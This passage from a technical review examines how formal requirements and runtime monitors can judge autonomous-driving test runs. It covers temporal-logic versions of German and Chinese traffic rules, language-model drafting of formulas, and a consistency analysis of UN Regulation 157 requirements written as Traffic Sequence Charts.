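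FOMAAD's *A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems* instead records each simulation and checks the log afterwards. This doesn't save machine time by stopping runs early, but it helps with debugging, because an engineer who corrects a faulty requirement can check the old recordings against it without rerunning the simulations. A team could use both methods, stopping runs in which the planned scenario can no longer occur and recording the rest in full.

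### What anyone has measured

There appears to be no published controlled comparison of the hours testers spend on the same campaign with and without formal monitors. Neither the RoadLogic paper nor the 2020 study reports working time. RoadLogic's timings cover computation, including monitoring, but not the time a person needs to write a description or notice that it permits a false overtake.

Interviews suggest that judging runs may not be the main burden. In *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries and identified 13 challenges, none of which is the time spent judging individual runs. The experts complained about unclear acceptance criteria and about occasional failures, which can tie up test teams, system owners and suppliers trying to reproduce them. A monitor can show when a failure began in a recording, but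 it cannot reproduce the failure. Unclear criteria add to the work of formalisation, since somebody has to settle them before writing the formula. Nine interviews are a small sample, and the researchers recruited seven of the experts through existing contacts, so other companies may well have different problems.

Connecting a monitor to a simulator also takes work, which a team has to do once for each simulator, whatever the number of requirements. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports considerable engineering effort to connect a testing tool called RvADS to the LGSVL simulator. The tool's developers had to build a controller that enforces the scenarios and an interface that supplies the monitor with data. Some of the faults they then found were in the simulator itself, so engineers still have to sort the alarms by cause. Monitors might help with this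 sorting. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) proposes monitors that raise an alert when a run leaves the conditions for which a simulation model is valid, naming the variable and the time step. The paper says this should reduce the need for expert judgement but does not measure by how much.

The closest measurement of labour comes from *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting*, a 1999 case study of telephone software at the manufacturer Nortel. Engineers spent 11 person-days on a formal model and derived tests from it. Executing these tests took 5 person-days, compared with 14 for the existing process, even though there were 269 test units instead of 96. This saved nine person-days in a single round, partly because the engineers using the existing process spent a lot of time revising vague test cases. The engineers used the model to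 generate tests, not to judge them, so the figures cannot be used to calculate the labour that monitors save. They do show that formalisation can quickly save almost as much labour as it requires when the alternative is laborious enough.

According to AIT's catalogue of testing methods, a monitor does not supply test inputs or ensure that the tests cover enough situations. Using a monitor therefore does not reduce the work of choosing scenarios.

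### Drafting requirements with language models

A language model can draft the formula if writing it by hand takes too much work. An early system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into temporal logic with an accuracy of about 73%, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, by then an old model, translate 20 rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived these rules from the solid white line. The model got 15 rules right when the prompt made it first describe the traffic scene and state the rule's implicit assumptions. With two simpler prompts, it got 12 and 11 right.

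Newer models translate requirements more accurately, especially if somebody checks the result. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested seven models on 500 requirements that experts had written for driving, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best model translated 89% correctly into signal temporal logic at the first attempt. Ye and Yin then had each formula translated back into ordinary language, so that a user could compare it with what they meant. One requirement was that a blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The draft formula, translated back, only required the blind to be closed at some point in the next five minutes, an error that a user can see without training in logic.

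With such corrections, the two best models reached 99.2%. In this experiment another language model simulated the user, supplying the corrections and deciding when to accept a formula, so the figure depends on that model's decisions. Human experts separately checked 634 accepted formulas and found five wrong. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users. With the four strongest models, the users accepted a formula for at least 92.5% of the requirements, after an average of 0.3 to 1.2 corrections. Ye and Yin do not report how long this took.

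Five wrong formulas in 634 is a low error rate, but while a tired human reviewer's slip affects one run, a wrong formula can produce a wrong verdict in every run where the error matters, in every release, until somebody notices.

A program can easily catch some errors in scenario specifications. Zeng and colleagues had six recent models draft specifications and ran each draft through a program that checks, among other things, whether all the terms exist and the speeds are physically possible. The program rejected 111 of 698 first drafts and sent them back to the model for repair; 61 of the 111 could not have run at all. But a well-formed draft can still be wrong. Of the 543 attempts that reached the next stage and failed to produce a valid scenario, 408 had a road condition that the program could not satisfy. Typically the draft required a car crossing or turning at a junction to stay within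 the tested car's road. If such a condition were used as a requirement for test runs, it would raise a false alarm at almost every junction.

The labour a language model saves depends on how much of the 40 hours goes into drafting the formula. If drafting takes ten hours and the model reduces them to almost nothing, the team breaks even after 1,500 runs instead of 2,000. The other 30 hours go into choosing thresholds, trying the formula on runs with a known outcome and convincing a colleague that it matches the requirement. Skimping on this work would be a mistake, because the resulting false alarms recur with every release.

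## Motorway traffic rules written as formulas

Researchers wrote the obstacle chart and the cruise-control formula for their own experiments. Traffic law is a more obvious source of requirements for an approval test, because the manufacturer cannot choose its wording and UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the function to obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in. But legislators wrote those rules for people, and a program can check them only if they are put in a different form.

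In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich translated nine rules for German motorways into temporal logic (*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*). They drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. The rules cover safe distance, speed, braking, overtaking on the right and the emergency lane, among other things.

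### From a sentence to a formula

Under German law, the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop behind it, even if it brakes suddenly. The rule does not specify how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, how quickly the driver behind reacts, or which cases "generally" excludes.

Maierhofer and colleagues first rewrote the rule more fully in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. In their version, the automated vehicle must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the automated vehicle has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore a safe distance. The legal sentence does not mention cut-ins, but without this exception any driver could put the automated vehicle in breach by moving in front of it.

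The next step was to define predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false at a given moment.

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Same lane | The two vehicles share at least one lane. |
| In front | The other vehicle's rear is ahead of the automated vehicle's front. |
| Cut-in | The other vehicle occupies several lanes, including part of the automated vehicle's lane, and is heading towards that lane. |
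| Safe distance | The gap between the two vehicles is larger than a calculated minimum. |

A temporal formula then combines them:

always [ same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬ once in the last 3 s (cut-in ∧ previously ¬ cut-in) ⇒ safe distance ]

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "implies". The part in round brackets is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when the other vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so just before. Without "previously ¬ cut-in", the three seconds would restart at every moment of the manoeuvre, and a slow cut-in would give the automated vehicle much more time. The exception applies only when the other vehicle cuts in. If the automated vehicle moves in too close behind another vehicle, it is in breach at once.

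Measurement noise can still cause a false pass under this definition, even though the formula expresses the rule correctly. If noise makes the other car seem to point away from the lane for a tenth of a second in the middle of its cut-in, the monitor registers the end of one cut-in and the start of another, and allows another three seconds.

### The distance formula and its margin

The minimum distance compares how far each vehicle travels before it stops:

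d = v² / 2b − u² / 2B + v·t

Here v is the speed of the automated vehicle, b its braking deceleration and t its reaction time. The car ahead drives at speed u and brakes with deceleration B. If the automated vehicle drives at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s, both brake at 8 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.4 s, the minimum distance is 56.25 − 39.06 + 12, or about 29.2 m.

As in the cruise-control experiment, the robustness value is the actual gap minus the required gap, so a gap of 31 m gives about +1.8 and a gap of 28 m about −1.2. The value for "always" is the smallest value during the run, and the value for "eventually" is the largest. If two conditions must both hold, the result is the smaller of their values, and if either is enough, it is the larger. In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider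 such a margin useful for laws that demand a "sufficient" distance.

In an invented example, a car cuts in 18 m ahead of an automated vehicle travelling at 30 m/s and stays at 25 m/s. The automated vehicle brakes gently, at 2 m/s², starting as soon as the cut-in begins in one run and one second later in the other. The table uses the same braking and reaction values as before.

| Time since cut-in began | Brakes at once: gap | Robustness value | Waits 1 s: gap | Robustness value |
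|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18 m | −11.2 | 18 m | −11.2 |
| 1 s | 14 m | −7.1 | 13 m | −16.2 |
| 2 s | 12 m | −1.6 | 9 m | −12.1 |
| 3 s | 12 m | +5.5 | 7 m | −6.6 |

The negative values in the first three seconds do not count, because the exception covers them. When the exception ends, the car that braked at once has a margin of 5.5 m, while the other is still 6.6 m short and receives the verdict "violated". In the first run, the gap has hardly grown over the previous second, but the margin improved because the automated vehicle slowed down and needs less room.

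A robustness value of 1.8 m means little if the position measurements may be wrong by 2 m. Robustness values for different rules are also hard to compare, since 3 m of missing distance and 3 km/h of excess speed have no common scale unless one is defined. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating the predicates first and giving the monitor only true or false, so their verdicts are yes or no.

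### What the formulas say about human drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. The recordings had no slip roads, so the group left out the rule on making room for entering vehicles.

| Rule | Vehicles violating it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 37.1% |
| Speed limits | 22.1% |
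| No unnecessary braking | 5.1% |
| Not driving faster than traffic on the left | 0.8% |
| Not impeding the traffic flow | 0.2% |
| No stopping; no reversing or U-turns; emergency lane | 0% |
| At least one of these rules | 63.4% |

The shares for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, only slightly more than the share of vehicles that broke at least one rule, so very few vehicles can have broken more than one. This may be because tailgaters are held up by the vehicle ahead, while speeders have a clear road. Almost two thirds of ordinary drivers would fail a test that required them to obey every rule for the few seconds of a recording.

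These results do not justify a pass criterion of "no worse than human drivers", because a function could meet it while following too closely in a third of its runs. The distance rule was also lenient by human standards, since Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 10 m/s². A person who takes 1 s to react needs another 21 m at 30 m/s. An automated vehicle can react faster, and the Munich group argues that it could therefore obey the rules strictly without necessarily disturbing traffic. A strict criterion seems reasonable for distance and speed.

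Recordings of human drivers are more useful for testing the formulas. If a formula reports a violation for most drivers, either most drivers break the law or the formula lacks an exception, and someone has to look at examples to find out which. Each recording lasts only a few seconds, so a car may have cut in just before it began, and the monitor would then wrongly report a violation by the driver behind. The monitor also counts a violation lasting a tenth of a second the same as one lasting the whole recording.

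No vehicle stopped or made a U-turn in the recordings. The zeros in the table therefore suggest that these rules raise no false alarms in normal traffic, but they do not show that the monitor would detect a real U-turn.

### Formulas for dangerous situations

Temporal logic can also describe the situations in which a function should be tested. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) does this for an international test-scenario standard that grew out of work by Japanese car makers. The standard combines three kinds of motorway section, two behaviours of the tested vehicle (keeping or changing its lane) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating) to give 24 scenarios.

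All 24 formulas have the same structure. The two vehicles must first be at a safe distance for a short time, the road must be of the right kind, and the vehicles' behaviour must then lead to danger. In every formula, "danger" means that the vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways. For the lengthwise distance, Reimann and colleagues use the formula from the cruise-control experiment in CARLA, which also allows for the following car accelerating before it reacts.

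Reimann and colleagues tested seven of the formulas on highD. In 32,398 recorded encounters between two cars, danger arose after at least 0.6 s of safety. Formulas that followed the standard literally matched 74% of these encounters. They missed many of the others because they define an "accelerating" car as one that is faster than the tested car, and a "decelerating" car as one that is slower. When the group also accepted cars that were actually speeding up or slowing down, and relaxed the conditions about which car was ahead, the share rose to 96%. The formulas raised no false alarms, but they could not have, because each contains the same test for danger that the group had used to select the encounters.

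Such a monitor could confirm that a planned cut-in took place, or search recorded traffic for cut-ins to use in tests. It would not label them reliably, because a slow car that cuts in may match both the cut-in and the deceleration scenario. The count also depends on how a dangerous cut-in is defined. Reimann and colleagues found 9,364 in highD, while an earlier study of the same recordings found 7,219 with one measure of danger and 144 with another. A manufacturer that reports how many cut-ins its function has handled successfully should therefore also publish the formula used to count them.

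### Thresholds taken from real traffic

Many legal rules contain no numbers. Chinese law, for example, allows a lane change only if it does not "impede" other vehicles, and a turning car may not "interfere" with traffic going straight ahead. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Yu, Zhao and colleagues derived thresholds for such words from recordings of Chinese traffic. They looked for behaviour that neither risked a crash nor made other drivers change what they were doing. They counted the car behind as disturbed if it decelerated at more than 0.7 m/s² or swerved out of its usual track.

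Some rules were easy to write as formulas. Chinese law forbids driving on the line between two lanes, but every lane change crosses it. In 99% of 1,753 complete lane changes, the car was on the line for no more than six seconds, so the monitor reports a violation only when a car stays on the line longer than that.

Deciding when a lane change impedes the car behind was harder. Of 767 suitable lane changes, only 33 clearly disturbed the other driver, and many undisturbed drivers had been just as close. With the threshold that Yu and colleagues chose, the monitor missed 8 violations but wrongly reported 160 harmless lane changes, so most of its alarms on these data were false. For left turns across oncoming traffic, they chose a time difference of 3.4 s, which produced 9 false alarms and 42 missed violations. Although both thresholds came from the same procedure, an engineer would need to interpret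 the monitor's results differently in the two cases.

Two rules set legal minimums of 100 km/h in the left of two lanes and 50 m for following distance. On the motorway recordings, the monitor found that 95% of the vehicles it checked violated the speed rule and 84% violated the distance rule. Yu and colleagues attribute this to slight congestion, and few drivers could meet either minimum in dense traffic. If the formulas were used as pass criteria, a car would fail for driving slower than 100 km/h in a traffic jam. They need an exception for congestion, like the ones the Munich group wrote into several of its own rules.

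Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor in an automated truck. It recognised three staged violations on a test track, and each check took about 1.3 milliseconds. Computing time is therefore not a serious obstacle. The different answers for a car at 30 m/s behind another at 25 m/s show that the numbers used in the formulas are a larger obstacle.

| Source of the numbers | Required gap |
|---|---|
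| Maierhofer and colleagues | 24 m |
| Worked example above | 29 m |
| German rule of thumb (half the speed in km/h, in metres) | 54 m |
| Reimann and colleagues | 71 m |
| Safe-distance formula in Yu and colleagues | 198 m |

Not all of these are meant as legal limits. Yu and colleagues, for example, used theirs only as an indicator while choosing thresholds. But a manufacturer could take any of them from a published paper, and a 60 m gap would pass under three of them and fail under two.

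### Open terms and human judgement

The main objection to translating traffic law into formulas is that the law often deliberately leaves the decision to a person. A driver must not "endanger" others or must "generally" keep a certain distance, and a court decides in each case what that means. A formula replaces this judgement with fixed conditions, which will sometimes be wrong in cases nobody thought of.

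A DLR team met this problem when it formalised motorway rules with a car manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems. Westhofen and colleagues describe the work in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). The work covered 111 rules, which needed more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these terms could not be defined completely, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts. But these terms occur in so many rules that the team could completely formalise only 62% of them.

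Maierhofer and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records the scene around it. The argument is good for quantities such as gaps and speeds, but it does not help with "generally", because even the most exact recording does not show which exceptions a court would accept. Courts also keep adding detail, as with the 20 rules on the solid white line that Zin and colleagues used.

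Some terms that seem to call for judgement can be defined mostly by physics. For example, whether a car can still stop safely when a traffic light turns amber depends on its speed, distance from the stop line, brakes and reaction time. In *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025) turned European traffic-light law into plain-language requirements, then temporal logic and finally a monitor. In simulation, the car obeyed the lights at 30, 50 and 70 km/h. The remaining difficulty was perception, as the system had trouble telling the relevant light from others beside it when closer than 25 m.

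"Endanger" is harder to write as a formula, because a driver can endanger someone without hitting them, so the monitor has to consider what could have happened. In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) describe a program that forecasts the consequences of each choice open to a car and gives each choice a separate verdict. In their example, a car travelling at 5 m/s must choose between two lanes. The car ahead in the left lane is also travelling at 5 m/s, so the two would never collide. The car ahead in the right lane is 5.5 m away and travelling at 2 m/s, so a collision would follow in 1.8 s. The program requires more than two seconds and therefore rejects the right lane. A check takes less than a millisecond. The verdict holds only if the other cars keep their present acceleration, as the forecast assumes.

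Thresholds that physics does not determine have to be agreed, and Yu and colleagues want government agencies and other interested parties to set them together. This would stop manufacturers from choosing whichever number suits their function, but a single number may not fit all conditions. On a wet road where both cars can brake at only 5 m/s², the required gap in the worked example rises from 29.2 m to 39.5 m. The parties would therefore have to specify the road conditions to which each threshold applies.

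Rules can also conflict, for instance when a car has to cross a line to avoid an obstacle. One proposal, called a rulebook, ranks the rules by importance, with avoiding a collision above staying in lane. Under a strict ranking, obeying any number of minor rules does not make up for breaking a major one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies ranked rules to planning a car's path. Judging a test run is harder, because the monitor must also determine whether the car had to break the minor rule. If the car could have avoided the obstacle by braking in its lane, crossing the line was a violation. Ranking the rules is a policy decision that a manufacturer should not make alone.

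Maierhofer and colleagues wrote a plain-language version of each rule so that lawyers could read and review both the thresholds and the ranking. But a lawyer who approves that version has not checked the formula or the program. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of the word "vehicle", which to a lawyer may include a tram, while an engineer trains the car's object recognition only on vehicles with tyres. Traffic Sequence Charts might help lawyers check more of the translation, and machine-checked proofs can show that a program matches its formula, but neither would reveal that the object recognition was not trained on trams.

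The remaining option is to let the monitor return an undecided result. For each rule with a vague term, Westhofen and colleagues wrote one formula to detect clear compliance and another to detect clear violations. They read "generally" in the distance rule as definitely exempting vehicles in a convoy and possibly exempting cars that are just moving off in a queue. The first formula therefore requires every car outside a convoy to keep a safe distance, whatever its speed. The second reports a violation only if a car outside a convoy follows too closely while travelling faster than 10 m/s. If the car follows too closely at 8 m/s, the result is undecided, and the tester can refer the run to a human.

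More data will not settle such a run, unlike the inconclusive runs in earlier examples. Westhofen and colleagues accept that a monitor will never agree with a legal expert in every case, but they want the expert to agree whenever the monitor reports compliance. This is the right priority for approval, where a false pass does more harm than an unnecessary review. However, the reviews can become expensive. If one run in twenty needs a lawyer, a campaign of 1,000 runs produces 50 legal questions for every release, although one written answer may settle many similar runs.

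## UN Regulation 157 written as 23 formal requirements

Unlike traffic law, Regulation 157 is written for engineers and technical services, and much of it is already stated in seconds, metres and rates of braking. It should therefore be easier to translate into formal requirements.

### What the regulation requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving vehicles with an automated lane keeping system. Once the driver switches it on, the system steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without further help. It may drive only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force from January 2021, limited speed to 60 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz obtained a German approval under it that year. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only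 if it can change lanes by itself when it has to bring the car to a safe stop.

When the system meets a situation that it cannot handle, such as roadworks, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. It must make this request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. The system switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². If a collision is imminent, the system instead carries out an emergency manoeuvre, in which it may brake as hard as the car can or swerve.

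### Two students and a solver

For his doctoral dissertation, *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, Becker (2025) asked two bachelor's students to write 23 of the regulation's requirements as Traffic Sequence Charts, then had a program search the charts for contradictions. He defended the dissertation at the University of Oldenburg in October 2025. The work tests the requirements against each other and does not monitor a vehicle, but its results matter for monitoring because a monitor built from contradictory charts would fail cars for violations that no car could avoid.

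The students worked independently. Becker gave them the same set of symbols, a naming scheme and four on/off values for the state of the system: activated, transition demand, minimum risk manoeuvre and emergency manoeuvre. The regulation leaves part of the list of unplanned events to the manufacturer, so he told both students to use an approaching emergency vehicle for that part. He did not review their charts before the analysis, and the students had to finish all 23 before they could try the analysis.

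Each chart describes a situation and what must happen in it. The program checks whether the situations in a set of charts can arise together and, if so, whether a car could then do everything the charts require. If it could not, the set is inconsistent. The program also checks whether any run could match a single chart. It translates the charts into mathematical conditions and passes them to a solver. Becker preferred missing some contradictions to raising false alarms, so the program reports only those it can prove under his definition.

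The 23 charts can form more than eight million sets. This gives about 96.5 million cases, which corresponds to counting each set once for every chart in it (23 × 2²²). The program can skip nearly all of them. For example, if two charts contradict each other, it does not need to check the larger sets that contain both. The analysis of the first student's charts, which Becker calls Version A, finished within a day on a server running up to 50 solvers in parallel.

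| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's approach | Cover as many situations as possible | Cover only what the text describes |
| Cases | About 96.5 million | Single charts and pairs only |
| Cases skipped | About 96.3 million | Not reported |
| Cases passed | 200,409 | Not reported |
| Inconsistent single charts | 3 | 4 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 46 | 25 |
| Inconsistent triples | 10 | Not analysed |

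The totals of 59 and 29 are not directly comparable, because Becker did not analyse larger sets for Version B.

### Real faults

Version A's chart for cut-ins contains a timing condition that can never be met. Under the regulation, the system must avoid certain collisions if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The student wrote this as t1 ≥ t1 + 0.72 s, which requires a time to be later than itself. A monitor that used this condition as written to decide when the rule applies would never apply it, so a car would pass even if it hit a vehicle cutting in.

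Another chart in Version A requires the acceleration of the car ahead to be zero or more in one phase and negative from the first instant of the next. This is impossible if acceleration changes smoothly, because it would have to be both at the moment of the change. A monitor that reads ten values a second might never detect the problem, since one recorded value can be zero and the next negative. In Version B, one chart requires a vehicle to jump from one lane to another, and two have a written condition on the hazard lights that contradicts the drawn symbol.

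Becker considers such jumps between consecutive drawings the most common error in these charts. In a smaller study, he analysed eight charts of German overtaking rules that a student employee had drawn in 2019. Six contained at least one jump, and the program found no further contradictions once the jumps were corrected. That analysis took 32 seconds.

Some pairs of charts in Version A contradict each other. For example, the regulation prescribes a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead that grows with speed. The student drew a case for each range of speeds but none for when the automated car is stationary, so the chart conflicts with the requirement to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The United Nations text applies these distances only "while the ALKS vehicle is not at standstill". A monitor without this exception would report a violation whenever the car stopped in a traffic jam, and a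 system limited to 60 km/h would do much of its driving in traffic jams.

Two other charts concern the minimum risk manoeuvre. One requires the car to keep decelerating, with no end specified, and the other requires it to come to a standstill. Once stopped, the car could meet the first requirement only by reversing. The student presumably thought it obvious that braking ends when the car stops.

Unstated priorities between requirements cause subtler problems. The chart on vehicles driving alongside describes normal driving, but it conflicts with the chart that defines hard braking as an emergency manoeuvre. An engineer reading the regulation would assume that an emergency takes precedence over ordinary speed adjustments, but a program must include that rule explicitly. Becker notes that texts often leave such priorities implicit, so an experienced engineer could also fail to specify them.

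The alongside chart also conflicts with those on following distance and on stopping behind a stationary vehicle, because it does not fully describe when it should apply. Elsewhere in Version A, the student drew part of a requirement's condition as behaviour that the car had to produce. Becker attributes this to inexperience, as the student had previously used the charts only to describe test cases. He concludes that the analysis can't replace thorough training in using the charts.

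### Contradictions that depend on the definition

Many of the reported pairs are harmless. For example, one requirement is that the system must switch itself off at the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre, and another is that it must keep the car in its lane while it is active. A car can obey both, one after the other, but the program reports a contradiction because switching the system off ends the situation in which the lane-keeping requirement applies.

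Becker attributes these results to a possible gap in his own definition of consistency. All 25 pairs in Version B are of this kind, so the only real faults there are in the four single charts. The same cause accounts for "many" pairs in Version A, but he gives no number, so it is impossible to say how many of the 46 an engineer would have to correct.

He suggests that the program should accept a pair if one requirement only prevents the other from applying at the same time. This would remove the harmless results, but it could also hide real faults. In another of his case studies, one chart required cars to stay in the right-hand lane, without the legal exceptions. A second chart, on lane changes, could therefore never apply as long as cars obeyed the first. The program needs to distinguish requirements that are temporarily inapplicable from those that can never apply.

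Version B looks better in these results partly because it covers fewer situations. A chart that omits a situation cannot conflict with another chart about it. If the regulation requires something in that situation, a monitor built from Version B would wrongly pass a violation, and the consistency analysis would not reveal the omission.

### Charts that agree with each other but not with the text

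The analysis does not compare the charts with the regulation. Version A differs from the regulation in several ways that a solver looking for contradictions would not be expected to report.

The chart for following distance divides speeds into steps and uses the 30 km/h time gap, about 1.3 s, for all speeds between 20 and 30 km/h. The regulation instead requires interpolating between the values in its table, which gives 1.21 s at 21 km/h. At that speed the chart requires 7.6 m and the regulation 7.1 m, so a car that keeps 7.3 m complies with the regulation but fails the chart's requirement. In the chart for unanswered transition demands, the time limit is "more than 9 s", while the regulation allows the minimum risk manoeuvre after ten seconds at the earliest. A manoeuvre that began after 9.5 s would therefore satisfy the chart but be too early under the regulation.

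A careful reviewer could find both errors by comparing numbers. The requirement on vehicles alongside is harder to review because the system must adjust its speed or position "if necessary" and "as appropriate". The student who wrote Version A included a case that the text doesn't mention, in which two other vehicles merge from different lanes. The other student kept to situations in the text. If cars merged from both sides in a test, a monitor built from Version A would have a requirement that applied, and one built from Version B probably would not. Either student could defend the choice by pointing to the regulation.

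Two careful readers of one legal text can therefore produce different monitors, even with the same symbols and instructions. Two bachelor's students are a small sample, and experienced engineers might have agreed more often, but experience would not settle what "appropriate" means. The formal reading of a rule must mean the same as the legal one, which Becker and his co-authors call the congruence problem in their study of 111 German traffic rules, published in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues. A solver could help by searching for a run that satisfies one version of a requirement and violates the other, which would give lawyers and engineers a concrete drive to discuss. Becker did not compare his two versions in this way or test them on recorded drives, so his results give no estimate of how often their verdicts would differ.

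Even a correct translation becomes outdated when the regulation changes. The students worked from the original version, under which the car must not cross any lane marking. The version in force since 2023 prohibits unintentional crossings and allows lane changes under certain conditions. Version A's lane-keeping chart would now report a violation for every permitted lane change, and its maximum-speed chart still sets the limit at 60 km/h. Several paragraphs on the minimum risk manoeuvre also have new numbers, so an old number may now refer to a different requirement.

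Further changes have been proposed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the new general regulation on automated driving systems. In September 2026 a UN working party also approved a draft on systems that can operate in several countries, which is due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Anyone who maintains a set of formal requirements has to check every such amendment.

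### A formula for cut-ins

For some cut-ins the regulation provides a test that a program can compute directly. The system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if three conditions hold:

- The other car is slower and keeps its speed.
- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before it reaches a reference point. It reaches this point when the outside of its front tyre is 0.3 m beyond the lane marking.
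- At the reference point, the time to collision is greater than v / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the difference in speed.

The last condition describes a system that reacts in 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². Multiplying the time limit by v gives the required gap in metres, v²/12 + 0.35v. If the automated vehicle is 20 km/h faster than the other car, v is 5.56 m/s, the limit is 0.81 s and the gap is 4.5 m. At a difference of 40 km/h, the limit rises to 1.28 s.

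Version A uses a fixed limit of one second instead of the regulation's formula. At a speed difference of 20 km/h and a time to collision of 0.9 s, the regulation requires the system to avoid the collision and the chart does not. At 40 km/h and 1.1 s, the chart requires it and the regulation does not. Copying the formula would have prevented this disagreement, which did not involve interpreting a vague word.

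### Which collisions could a good driver avoid?

The formula covers only some cut-ins. In situations without a specific rule, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex contains two models of such a driver as guidance. The tester simulates the model driver in the same situation as the automated vehicle, and a collision counts as preventable only if the model driver avoids it.

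Both models need the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the other car's sideways movement. The second also uses the cars' lengths. The models apply when a car cuts in, when a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slow or stationary one, or when the car ahead brakes suddenly. The table gives their parameters for cut-ins.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the driver recognises a risk | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, and the time to collision is at most 2 s | The other car is slower and moving across, their paths could meet, and the gap is smaller than a calculated safe distance |
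| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Strongest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), or 0.85 g (8.3 m/s²) once the other car is fully in front; either is reached in 0.6 s | 6 m/s² |
| Braking when the risk is less acute | None | Up to 4 m/s² |

These values and the formula come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a list of amendments, includes four later supplements up to June 2025. Their summaries cover topics such as electromagnetic interference and lane changes by heavy vehicles, and include no change to the cut-in rule or the models.

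The formula and the models can give different results, as an invented cut-in shows. An automated vehicle travels at 60 km/h, and a car in the next lane at 40 km/h. The lanes are 3.5 m wide, and both cars are 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long. When the gap is 11.4 m, the other car starts to cut in at a lateral speed of 1 m/s. It reaches the reference point after 1.15 s. If the automated vehicle has not braked by then, the gap is 5.0 m and the time to collision is 0.90 s, which is above the limit of 0.81 s, so the system must avoid a collision.

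| | Braking begins after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| System assumed in the formula | 1.50 s | No collision, 0.5 m to spare |
| Model 1 | 1.53 s | Collision at a speed difference of about 11 km/h |
| Model 2 | 0.75 s | No collision, at least 2.5 m to spare |

The system assumed in the formula and the driver in Model 1 start braking at almost the same time. The system brakes fully at once, but the driver needs 0.6 s to build up the braking, and by then the gap has shrunk to 5 cm. The lower of Model 1's two braking values applies here, because the other car is not yet fully in front. Model 2 brakes much earlier because it reacts as soon as the other car begins to move across.

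If the automated vehicle crashed in this run, a monitor based on Model 1 would classify the crash as unpreventable and pass the vehicle. That would be a false pass, because the cut-in meets all three conditions of the binding rule and the models are only guidance. According to the United Nations text, a system may prevent some collisions that count as unpreventable for a human driver. A monitor should therefore apply the formula first and use a driver model only where the formula does not apply, for example when the other car brakes while cutting in. Testers would still have to agree on which model to use, because the two can give different verdicts.

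Computable rules also leave some room for different implementations. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, by de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) of the Dutch institute TNO, briefly describes Model 1 as a driver who brakes 0.6 s after the time to collision falls below 2 s. The regulation's table has 0.4 s and 0.75 s instead. A program written from the paper's description would avoid the collision in the example.

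De Gelder and Op den Camp mainly examine how much the result changes when testers reduce the other car's movement to a few parameters, such as constant forward and sideways speeds. They selected 362 cut-ins from the highD motorway recordings and simulated each with ten different starting gaps, first with the other car's recorded movement and then with simplified versions. They also simulated 819 cases in which a car ahead left the lane and 482 in which it braked. The simplification changed the outcome of some runs, and the size of the effect depended on the scenario type, driver model and pass criterion. Describing the movement differently, for example by including the other car's average acceleration or braking, could bring the results closer to those with the recorded movement.

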